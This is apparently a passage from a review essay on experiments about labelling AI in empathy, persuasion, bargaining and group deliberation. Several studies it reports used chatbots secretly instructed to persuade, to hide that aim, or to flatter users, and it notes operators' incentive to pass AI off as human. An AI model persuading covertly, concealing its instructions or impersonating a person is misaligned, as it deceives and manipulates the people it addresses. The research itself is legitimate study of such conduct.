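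Later work has found the label effect again. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, all of whom received replies written by AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which suggests that an AI label would do less to lower ratings of a factual summary of someone's point. Ratings of the supposedly human replies also fell when participants suspected that AI had helped to write them, so group members who polish their comments with AI may be rated somewhat lower if others suspect it.

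*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared replies from ChatGPT and physicians on an online forum. Readers gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that they believed a physician had written. An operator who cares only about such ratings therefore has a reason to conceal the AI.

People sometimes rate an AI's replies above a human's even when they know which are the AI's. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between replies from a human and from an AI, always labelled truthfully. In the first three of their four studies, people read about an upsetting or happy event, imagined themselves in it, and chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Yet in the second study they rated the AI's replies 0.84 points higher than the human's on a seven-point scale of how heard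 they felt. The gap shrank to 0.21 points in the third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders or from people whose replies others had rated as highly empathetic.

Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies received AI replies only when they had chosen them, so the results cannot show how people would feel about an AI that an organiser had imposed on them. Participants tended to avoid the AI beforehand but rate it well afterwards, which resembles the possible gap between joining a deliberation and taking part in one.

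Feeling heard by a facilitator also differs from feeling heard by the group. In a citizens' assembly, members may want their stories to reach the people who will vote on the recommendations. A reply from an AI might comfort them, but they would not learn from it whether any of those people had listened.

### Openness to opposing views

Members of a group have to listen to people they disagree with, and an AI label may help them do so. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people in total. Every participant read a message arguing against their own position on universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Everyone in an experiment read the same wording, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had produced it and others that it came from a human source.

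In the healthcare experiments, participants thought ChatGPT was less biased than another study participant (4.14 against 4.64), better informed (6.16 against 5.30) and less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59). They also rated ChatGPT more favorably than a supposed expert, with the largest gap on persuasive intent (5.26 against 6.54). On vaccination, people were more receptive to a message, more willing to share it and more interested in finding out more when they thought it was written by an AI called Bard rather than a social media influencer.

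In the gun control experiment, participants rated people on the other side at 40.5 on a feeling thermometer after a message attributed to an AI and at 36.0 after the same message attributed to an advocacy group. Both ratings are fairly cold, but the difference suggests that a message's attributed source can affect how people see their opponents as well as how they receive an argument.

Tormala, one of the researchers, explains the results in an interview with Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* He says that we tend to assume a human opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win, so we dismiss them. People expect an AI to know more and be impartial. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* discusses another possible reason, which is that giving way to a person can feel like losing face. People worry less about how a computer will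 judge them, so an AI's correction may threaten their pride less.

The last two experiments favor the AI because their human sources, an influencer and an advocacy group, usually have something to promote, while a fellow member of a citizens' assembly may not. The expert and the other study participant are fairer comparisons, but those experiments report only what people thought of the source. People can also be receptive to a message without changing their minds. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary, and *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant difference between AI and human labels in how far a message moved opinion.

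Results on advice show the opposite pattern. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants judged the same ChatGPT advice less effective and less authentic when they knew its source than when they believed another online worker had written it. They also recommended following it less closely. People who take advice have to trust the adviser's judgement, and they may think a person understands a problem better than a machine does. When people hear an opposing political argument, they are wary of the speaker's motives, and a machine may seem less threatening. This would explain why a label could improve people's opinion of an AI that presents the other side but worsen their opinion of one that advises a member on what to do.

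Tormala notes that the experiments did not depend on whether the messages were accurate, so openness to AI sources could also help misinformation spread. The belief that an AI is not trying to persuade may also be wrong, because a campaign group can instruct a chatbot to argue its case. An "AI" label alone does not disclose this, so group members who see it might be less wary of a chatbot that is as partisan as any advocate.

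### Cooperation and the share of the outcome

Some groups also divide money, time or influence. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people respond to artificial partners, and later work cites it for the finding that people tend to be less generous and cooperative towards AI in experimental games. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave an early statement of what this implies for disclosure. Efficiency here means how much the partners achieve together. If people cooperate less once they know a partner is a machine, disclosure leaves everyone with less, including the people it was meant to respect.

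Suppose a person and an AI each earn £3 in a round when both cooperate and £1 when they do not, and the AI always makes the same choice as the person. A person who cooperates in eight of ten rounds earns £26. If a label identifying the AI makes them cooperate in only five, they earn £20, so disclosure costs them £6. This loss depends on how strongly people react to the label, which experiments can measure.

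In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured how people in groups of three treat a participant they believe to be an AI. They analysed the decisions of 2,234 people in the United States, from 776 groups, who played ten rounds each. In every round, the group had 12 points to divide. Players proposed a division by selecting a cell on a grid and could not otherwise communicate. Any two players could settle the division by holding the same cell for ten seconds, even without the third. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value every second, reaching zero after two minutes. One round, chosen at random, decided each player's bonus.

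The screen showed each opponent as "Human" or "AI". Every player was human, and none knew how they appeared to the others. Because the researchers assigned the labels, the experiment isolates the effect of the label itself. At the end, only 9 per cent of participants said they had doubted that the opponents shown as AI were really AI.

In groups where some players were labeled as AI and others as human, those labeled as AI did worse on every measure in the table below. The opening offers come from players who faced one opponent with each label.

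| Measure | Shown as human | Shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Opening offer from a player shown as human | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Opening offer from a player shown as AI | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round. Even players labelled as AI offered less to an "AI" than to a "human", which makes sense because they did not know their own label.

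Players shown as AI earned less than players shown as human mainly because they received worse terms when included in a deal. Average payoff is roughly the chance of inclusion multiplied by the payoff when included. Players shown as human were 4.7 percentage points more likely to be included, which is worth roughly 4 pence a round at an average payoff of about 93 pence. They also received 12.3 pence more when included, which is worth about 11 pence a round because players joined some 86 per cent of deals. Worse terms therefore explain about 71 per cent of the gap, and checking only whether an AI delegate is included in the agreement would miss most of the disadvantage found here. In earlier experiments with the same game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of deals.

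Even when all three players accepted the same division, players shown as human still received an estimated 11.7 pence more (95 per cent confidence interval 7.3 to 16.1). The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, but it suggests that a unanimous deal may still be unfair. A player who knows that the other two can settle without them has a reason to accept a poor offer.

The gap did not clearly change over ten rounds with the same partners. It was nearly twice as large in groups where most players appeared to be human (22 pence) as in groups where most appeared to be AI (12 pence). An assembly with one AI among many people looks more like the human-majority groups, although those had only three players.

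Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether people would treat an AI better if it represented someone. Half of the groups read that some players might be AI agents, and the other half that some might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence with independent agents and 14.8 pence with delegates. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference between these gaps was less than a penny.

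An equivalence test narrowly failed to show that this difference was negligible, because the interval ran from −7.2 to 5.7 pence and the researchers' bounds were ±7.1 pence. The experiment provides little evidence that presenting an AI as a person's delegate protects that person, but it does not rule out a modest benefit.

Players in the game did not exchange reasons, so they were bargaining rather than deliberating. A delegate that could explain whom it represented might get a better deal than one identified only by a label on a grid. Godazgar and colleagues cite other experiments in which the difference between human and AI partners was smaller or undetectable when the AI acted fairly or the group shared cooperative norms. They also cite work on partner choice in which players' preferences changed as they learned from experience. The disadvantage of disclosing that a participant is an AI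 may therefore depend on how the AI behaves and what people can learn about it.

The result also matters for people mistaken for AI. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, participants mistook about 28 per cent of their human teammates for AI. A suspicion is weaker than an on-screen label and so may do less harm, but the players who lost money in the bargaining game were all humans whom others believed to be AI.

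### When aversion is a bias and when it is reasonable caution

For numerical advice there is a fairly clear standard. Suppose that your errors and your adviser's are independent and that neither of you tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate combination then gives the advice this weight:

weight on advice = (your typical error)² ÷ [(your typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

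If you and an adviser are equally accurate, the right weight to give the advice is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half of yours, it is 0.8. The formula ignores whether the adviser is a person or an algorithm, so a label should matter only as evidence about accuracy. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, the advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, which is usually much more accurate than a single guess. The right weight was therefore probably above 0.5, and participants gave the advice too little weight under either label, though they came closer to the right answer when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

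Some participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments showed a bias against a forecasting model. They had watched it forecast more accurately than a human and still bet on the human, which made them likely to earn a smaller bonus. Distrust of an AI is not necessarily a bias in someone who knows nothing about its record or has seen it invent a source.

Deliberation is harder to judge because some contributions can be assessed on their own, while others depend on who makes them. When the bot Alex asked whether a group had considered the reliability of AI in health care, members could assess the point without trusting Alex, so dismissing it because a machine raised it would be a bias. But a statement such as "I lost my benefits after missing one appointment" is evidence only if it happened to someone, and members should not believe an AI that says this about itself. Similarly, a tenant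 who says "I could live with a higher rent" gives the group information about what tenants will accept, but an AI that says so does not, because it pays no rent. In these cases the label gives members information they need, and they are right to give the statement less weight.

Members may also have good reason to be cautious when they do not know who runs an AI or what its instructions are. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention biased training data, opaque decisions about how models should behave, and control by companies that are often foreign. A facilitator chooses whom to prompt and which arguments to highlight, and members could struggle to notice a hidden slant in those choices. Trusting an AI more can be a mistake for the same reason. The participants who saw little persuasive intent in ChatGPT knew its name but not what instructions it had been given in that experiment.

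In bargaining, a smaller offer to an independent AI may harm nobody if the AI has no use for money. Players may also have expected a machine to accept less, in which case their low offers would be strategic rather than prejudiced. Godazgar and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Lack of harm is a much weaker excuse when the AI is a delegate, because the person it represents receives less, yet players treated delegates almost as badly as independent agents.

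## Whether disclosure weakens an AI's persuasion

A person can distrust an AI and still be persuaded by it, so ratings of trust or warmth do not show whether disclosure makes an AI less persuasive. Researchers test this by asking people for their opinion on a topic, presenting the AI's argument with or without a disclosure, and then asking for their opinion again.

Whether disclosure weakens an AI's persuasion depends on what people learn from it. Suppose a council puts an AI into an online discussion to win support for a new bus lane. Under identity disclosure, the other participants would learn only that it is an AI, while under intent disclosure they would learn that the council has instructed it to campaign.

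### Recognising an attempt to persuade

The persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994, holds that people learn over a lifetime to recognize persuasion. When they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, they stop treating the message as plain information. They may doubt it, think of counterarguments, leave the conversation or think worse of whoever is behind it. Reactance, an older idea from the psychologist Jack Brehm, adds a motive for resisting. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion want to reassert that freedom, especially on issues they care about.

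On this account, disclosure weakens persuasion only if it makes people notice something they would otherwise have missed. A "sales team" badge would make a big difference on a guest who praises a car at a party, but little difference in a car showroom, where customers already expect a sales pitch. The label "AI" does not reveal any aim, so the model gives little reason to expect it to produce resistance.

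People object to both AI and persuasion in political outreach when they think about it in advance. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine either a human campaigner or a chatbot contacting them to inform or persuade them about an issue they considered important. In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable than the human and more threatening to their freedom. They also judged persuasion less acceptable and more threatening than information. The experiment can't show whether such outreach would change people's minds, because participants didn't read any arguments.

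### Labels on a single message

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* covers the simplest case, a short written message. In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and gave their views again. GPT-4o had written every message, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors. One group was told that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third was not told who the author was.

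The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (−2.89 to 0.80). At the lower ends of these intervals, the loss from the AI label would be about 18 per cent of the messages' average effect compared with no label, and about 30 per cent compared with the human label. The study therefore does not rule out a modest advantage for a supposed human expert.

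In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. The labels described both the AI and human authors as experts, and the paper acknowledges that a plainer AI label might work differently. The messages relied on evidence and logic, so the label may have weakened them less than it would weaken a personal story.

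### Identity and intent disclosure in the same experiment

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026, days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

Each participant rated one of 60 policies on three 100-point scales, chatted with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They chose policies on which chatbots had changed many minds in an earlier experiment, because disclosure can only weaken persuasion that occurs. They told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The server that ran the chatbot had no record of which disclosure a participant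 had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the disclosure.

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (509 people) | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure (494 people) | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the partner was an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure (497 people) | The same, plus the chatbot's aim, its assigned position and its instructions, including the one to hide its aim | 6.3 points |

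The identity label had almost no effect. People in the labelled group started slightly less favourable to their policies than those in the unlabelled group (49.6 against 51.3), which left more room for their support to rise. After adjusting for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference between the groups at 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

The whole interval lies within the bounds they had set for an equivalence test, 3.7 points in either direction, so any effect of the label was small. Those bounds were fairly wide, at 29 per cent of the shift in the unlabelled group, but the interval would also have fitted within bounds of 2.1 points, or about 17 per cent of that shift.

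Adding the intent disclosure to the identity label cut persuasion roughly in half, by 6.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, although the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average and so may make the policies look more alike than they are.

Participants reacted much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Compared with people who saw only the identity label, those who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale) and thought of more counterarguments (0.49 points higher). About 15 per cent of those who saw the intent disclosure wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced" in the chat, compared with 7 to 8 per cent in each other group. They did not become significantly angrier. This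 kind of resistance is fairly encouraging for a deliberating group, because members who argue back are still discussing the issue. However, the researchers measured these reactions after people had given their final opinions, so the results cannot show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift.

The intent disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for organisations that use them. The identity label alone had neither effect.

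Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the intent disclosure as a whole, so they cannot say which part of it reduced persuasion. Some participants may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. A facilitator with no such instructions might lose less influence by disclosing its purpose. Only 79 per cent of the group later remembered the intent disclosure, so the effect could have been larger if everyone had absorbed it. The researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who did. But the effect might fade for users who see such notices every day.

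### Why the result may not carry over to forums

At the end of the experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had talked to. In the group with no disclosure, 98 per cent said an AI chatbot, compared with 99 per cent in the other two groups, so nearly everyone knew this without the label. Almost 30 per cent of the people who had seen no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

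This makes it hard for the experiment to show what happens when people learn that a supposed human is an AI. If a label works only by changing beliefs, then its average effect is roughly:

effect of the label = share of people whose belief it changes × effect of the new belief on each of them

In this experiment, the label could have changed whether people thought they were talking to a human for only about 2 per cent of participants. Even if these people would have moved twice as far without the label, by 25.2 points instead of 12.6, because they still thought they were talking to a human, the label would have lowered the average shift by only 0.02 × 12.6, or about 0.25 points. The experiment could not have detected such a small difference. The null result is therefore good evidence about people who know they are using a chatbot, but almost no evidence about forum readers who assume that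 other members are human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make a similar point about social media feeds, where users may not know who or what produced a post.

Yan and colleagues found that people are poor at recognising an undisclosed AI, so forum readers would learn much more from a label. In the American experiment with written messages, which is closer to this situation, 39 per cent of readers who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Among readers who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed an AI had written it.

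Dividing the confidence interval for the label's effect by 0.64 gives a rough range for the people whose beliefs changed, from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 3.1. So even for these readers, learning that an AI wrote the message probably removed no more than about 28 per cent of its effect. This is the most relevant figure for an unlabelled AI on a forum, but those readers saw only one message from a stranger. Forum members who discover that someone they have debated for weeks is an AI may feel deceived and react more strongly.

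### When an AI label did weaken the message

The clearest contrary result comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. The researchers recruited 554 people in the United States and the United Kingdom with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and each described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic that they believed. Some discussed it for three rounds with a chatbot that they knew to be an AI. Others had the same kind of conversation but were told that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers delayed the replies and ran the experiment only in office hours. In both groups, software rewrote the chatbot's messages in a human style, with occasional spelling mistakes, so that the wording would not differ.

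Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 12.94 points out of 100 when participants thought they were talking to a human and by 7.06 when they knew it was an AI. Disclosure therefore cut the effect by about 45 per cent. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought an AI would seem more neutral. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom.

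The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, but did no similar check in the AI-label group. If the 87 had stayed in and changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, the average fall under the human label would have been about 11.0 points, and the gap would have shrunk from 5.9 points to 4.0. If none of them had changed their minds, the fall would have been about 8.8 points and the gap 1.7. The human label would still have been more persuasive in both cases.

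The experiment also had no group that debated the conspiracy theory with an unlabelled partner. It compared honest disclosure with impersonation, so the 45 per cent is an estimate of what an operator might gain by lying. An operator who left the AI unlabelled would probably gain less, since some people would guess that they were talking to an AI.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had used a very similar procedure and found no significant difference in persuasion between a chatbot described as an AI and one described as an "expert". The 955 participants discussed either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Giving the chatbot a more human tone made no significant difference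 either.

The results may conflict because "expert" does not clearly mean a human. Boissin and colleagues read the comments of participants in the expert group and found that 45 per cent clearly wrote about a person, 21 per cent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The contrast between the two descriptions was therefore weaker than in the health experiment. But the result stayed the same when the researchers excluded people who had detected the AI, so the ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

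The effect of an AI label may also depend on the subject. The health researchers suggest that people pay closer attention to the source when the topic affects them personally, and that the public had grown warier of chatbots by the time of their experiment. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, provides some support for the first idea. It describes work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. If personal stakes matter, an assembly on hospital closures might react more strongly to an AI label than one on the rules for college sport.

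Disclosure can also reduce charitable donations. Niu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI helps until you say it does*, gave participants a charity's fundraising letter. Letters by humans and by AI increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the letter disclosed AI involvement, even if a human had written it and AI had only edited it. People may give partly because they believe that someone cared enough to ask, and the use of AI may suggest that nobody made the effort. The result suggests that a group member who acknowledges that an AI polished their appeal may make it less persuasive.

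Labels on images are another exception. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which respondents saw social media posts with AI-generated pictures. Labels lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels gave people a good reason to doubt the claims, because an AI-generated picture of a flooded street, unlike a photograph, is not evidence that the street flooded.

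### Warnings about how the AI behaves

Besides identifying a system as an AI, a disclosure can warn users about its behaviour without revealing its specific instructions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner above the chat gave one group no information and told a second only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and a fourth that such agreement could damage relationships and well-being.

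The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did little to change how convinced participants were that they were in the right, and did not make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

The changes in trust were small, at 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect on influence below 0.15 would not be meaningful. For willingness to make amends, the interval for the strongest warning stays within that limit. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for both warnings extend slightly beyond it, to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small protective effect is still possible.

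Flattery may work even on people who recognise it. The warnings did not reduce participants' sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and this feeling may explain why it still influenced them. People may also have accepted that the chatbot generally flatters users but believed it was right about them. The warnings described a general tendency, whereas the intent disclosure in the British experiment told people exactly what the chatbot would try to make them believe. If an AI facilitator encourages every member of a group, a general notice that it "may be too agreeable" could make members think less of it without making them more self-critical.

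Warnings about political bias have had more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Some participants were first warned that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, and it reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). As with the intent disclosure, people argued more instead of withdrawing.

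The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to remain truthful, and the warning made people more likely to keep a belief that experts consider mistaken, so the drop in persuasion was not an obvious benefit. A group member who disliked where a discussion was heading could use the same kind of warning to discredit an honest facilitator. The experiment shows that telling people about an AI's slant can make it less persuasive, even when the information is unfair.

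### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI with a hidden aim is especially persuasive in everyday use, as one might expect if disclosing an aim weakens persuasion. They built an AI assistant that 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. Everyone knew it was an AI, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding its aim, not its identity.

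For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Two other groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on payments of $1,500 a month, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

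This does not show that openness makes an AI more persuasive, because the two groups received very different amounts of argument. Forty per cent of people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument. When it did come up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open conversation also came right before the final questions, while the hidden arguments could be weeks old. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to give all participants the same arguments and vary only what participants know about the aim, as in the British experiment.

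A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to deliberation. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had instructions to present social media favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later. In everyday use, the assistant could argue its case only when the topic came up. In an assembly or a forum thread, everyone has come to discuss the topic, so an AI with a hidden aim could argue its case from the start. The 1-point result is therefore a poor guide to how much such an AI could influence a deliberating group.

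People exposed to the hidden campaign rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People in the open conversation noticed the persuasion far more, but they also changed their minds far more. Recognising persuasion may lead people to resist an argument without stopping it from influencing them. In the British experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points in the direction it argued for.

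### What separates the cases

People's existing beliefs about the source explain some of the variation in the effect of disclosure. They can learn much more from an AI label when they think they are talking to a journalist than when they already assume they are talking to a chatbot. But this cannot be the only factor, because labelling the author of the policy messages as AI had no detectable effect, even though most readers of the unlabelled messages did not think an AI had written them.

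Disclosure also seems to weaken persuasion more when it gives people a reason to doubt what they have read or heard. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to promote one side suggests that it may have left out the other side's best points, while learning only that it is a chatbot does not. This would explain why intent disclosure and bias warnings reduced persuasion but plain labels on policy arguments did not. The sycophancy warnings fit this explanation less well because they also gave people a reason for doubt, though people may need to know what an AI is doing in their own conversation before they discount what it says.

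The type of outcome is the least certain of the three explanations. The fundraising letters suggest that disclosure does more damage when an AI asks for money than when it argues about policy, and the sycophancy experiment suggests that trust in an AI changes more easily than its influence. However, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises, found that AI and human sources were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour across 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI did worse only at changing what people said they intended to do. If actions were generally more sensitive to an AI source than opinions, AI should have done worse at changing behaviour too.

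An openly labelled AI facilitator is much like the chatbot in the British experiment. Group members already know it is an AI, so repeating the label should change little, but disclosing that it was instructed to favour one outcome could greatly reduce its influence. An AI participant that passes as human hides both its identity and its aim. None of these experiments revealed both facts at once to people who had assumed they were dealing with a person, so the combined effect is unknown. It could well be larger than the effect of disclosing intent alone, because people would also learn that the operator had misled them. The experiments also used private conversations or single messages, whereas in a group, as in the chats with Alex, other members can challenge an AI's argument or adopt it.

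## Labelled and unlabelled AI in group discussions

Much of the evidence on labels comes from people who read a message or chat with an AI alone. In that setting, a disclosure can change what people think of an AI without much changing its influence, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warnings about flattery. In a group, members also watch how the others react. If one member writes "that's only a bot", the rest may drop the argument without weighing it. If a member takes up the argument instead, the others hear it from a person. A label could therefore have either a larger or a smaller effect in a group than in a private chat.

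Research on conformity gives another reason to study groups separately. In experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951, people often went along with a unanimous majority that was clearly wrong, but did so much less when even one other person disagreed. In her theory of the spiral of silence (1974), Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people keep quiet when they think they are outnumbered, which makes the dominant view look even more dominant. On both accounts, one dissenting voice can make it easier for others to speak. A machine's dissent may not have this effect, because members may not feel that the machine is on their side.

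People also seem to feign agreement with other people more than with machines. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how far participants' moral decisions followed those of humans, an AI, and an AI that gave its reasons. With humans, 56 per cent of the answers participants gave aloud differed sharply from the ones they wrote on their own forms at the same time. The figure was 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the AI that did not. If this holds in group discussions, an AI that passes as human could lead members to feign agreement, and a label might prevent some of it.

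### How the Alex experiments worked

Vuk and colleagues ran two experiments with the bot Alex, recruiting all participants online in the UK. Study 1 took place in July 2024 with 1,786 people, and Study 2 in December 2024 with 2,611. Study 2 introduced the AI labels and appears to be the only experiment so far in which researchers randomly assigned an AI label to a speaker in a live group discussion.

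To build Alex's list, two of the researchers independently sorted the 66 experts' survey answers into distinct arguments, from faster diagnosis to a patient's right not to know about a future illness. Each argument came with a short explanation.

Participants then waited online until four or five of them could form a group. Each group got a randomly chosen version of the chat. Members filled in a survey before and after a ten-minute discussion of whether health care should use AI. At two, five and eight minutes, Alex posted a missing argument as a "Have you considered…?" question, followed by the explanation. It did not ask anyone to respond.

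In Study 1, some groups had no bot, some had "Alex" and some had "Alex (Moderator)". Study 2 repeated these three versions and added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". Messages from either kind of moderator appeared in orange. The researchers had preregistered three hypotheses:

- Members would mention more distinct arguments in groups with the bot.
- Members would contribute more equally.
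- Members would find the discussion more representative of different views.

For each outcome they also planned to ask whether the AI label mattered, without predicting a direction.

### What the bot changed

The bot widened the range of arguments. The table shows how many distinct arguments the members of an average group voiced, excluding the bot's messages. The last column shows the bot's effect on the number of arguments each member mentioned, compared with groups without a bot.

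| Label on the bot | Study 1, per group | Study 2, per group | Study 2, effect per member (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 | – |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 | −0.01 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | not tested | 16.4 | 0.06 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 | 0.23 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | not tested | 16.6 | 0.15 |

In Study 2, groups with a "Moderator" voiced 13 per cent more arguments than groups without a bot, and groups with an "AI Moderator" voiced 8 per cent more. The per-member effect was statistically significant for both moderators but for neither participant version. In Study 1, the effect had also been significant for the plain "Alex" (0.16), but this did not replicate in Study 2.

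These increases may consist largely of members repeating what Alex said. The language model GPT-4o counted the arguments by checking members' comments against the expert list that Alex drew from, so a member who repeated one of Alex's arguments raised the count. Alex introduced up to three arguments per chat, so repetition alone could account for even the largest increase, which was 2.0. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's coding in 80 per cent of a sample of comments.

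In the published excerpts, members sometimes built on Alex's points. When a "Moderator" version of Alex mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, a member called Baldwin agreed and added that it could replace a nurse in detecting problems. Another member then asked about mass unemployment among nurses. But in a different group, when the version called just "Alex" raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing health systems, the next speaker replied to someone else.

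The bot had close to zero effect on how evenly members contributed, whichever label it had. In Study 2, members of groups with the bot felt that people had less equal opportunity to take part, by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations, although the actual balance was the same. This difference in perception did not appear in Study 1.

Members also tended to rate the discussion as less representative, contrary to the third hypothesis. In Study 2 the drop was 0.19 for both the "Moderator" and the "AI Moderator", 0.15 for the "AI Participant" and a non-significant 0.07 for the plain "Alex". Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's interruptions did not always fit the conversation, and that a list of expert arguments leaves out fringe opinions, so people who hold them may have felt less represented. Members gave nearly identical ratings with the two moderators, which suggests that they minded the interruptions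 more than the use of a machine to make them.

### Whether the label made no difference

Vuk and colleagues conclude that labelling the bot as AI did not affect the results. They base this on non-significant differences between the labelled and unlabelled versions, which do not show that the versions were equal.

Adding "AI" to the moderator's label reduced the moderator's effect on each member's count by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations (standard error 0.06; 95 per cent confidence interval for the change about −0.20 to 0.04). The unlabelled moderator's effect was 0.23, so the best estimate is that the label removes about a third of the benefit. The data are also consistent with the label removing as much as 87 per cent of the benefit or increasing it slightly.

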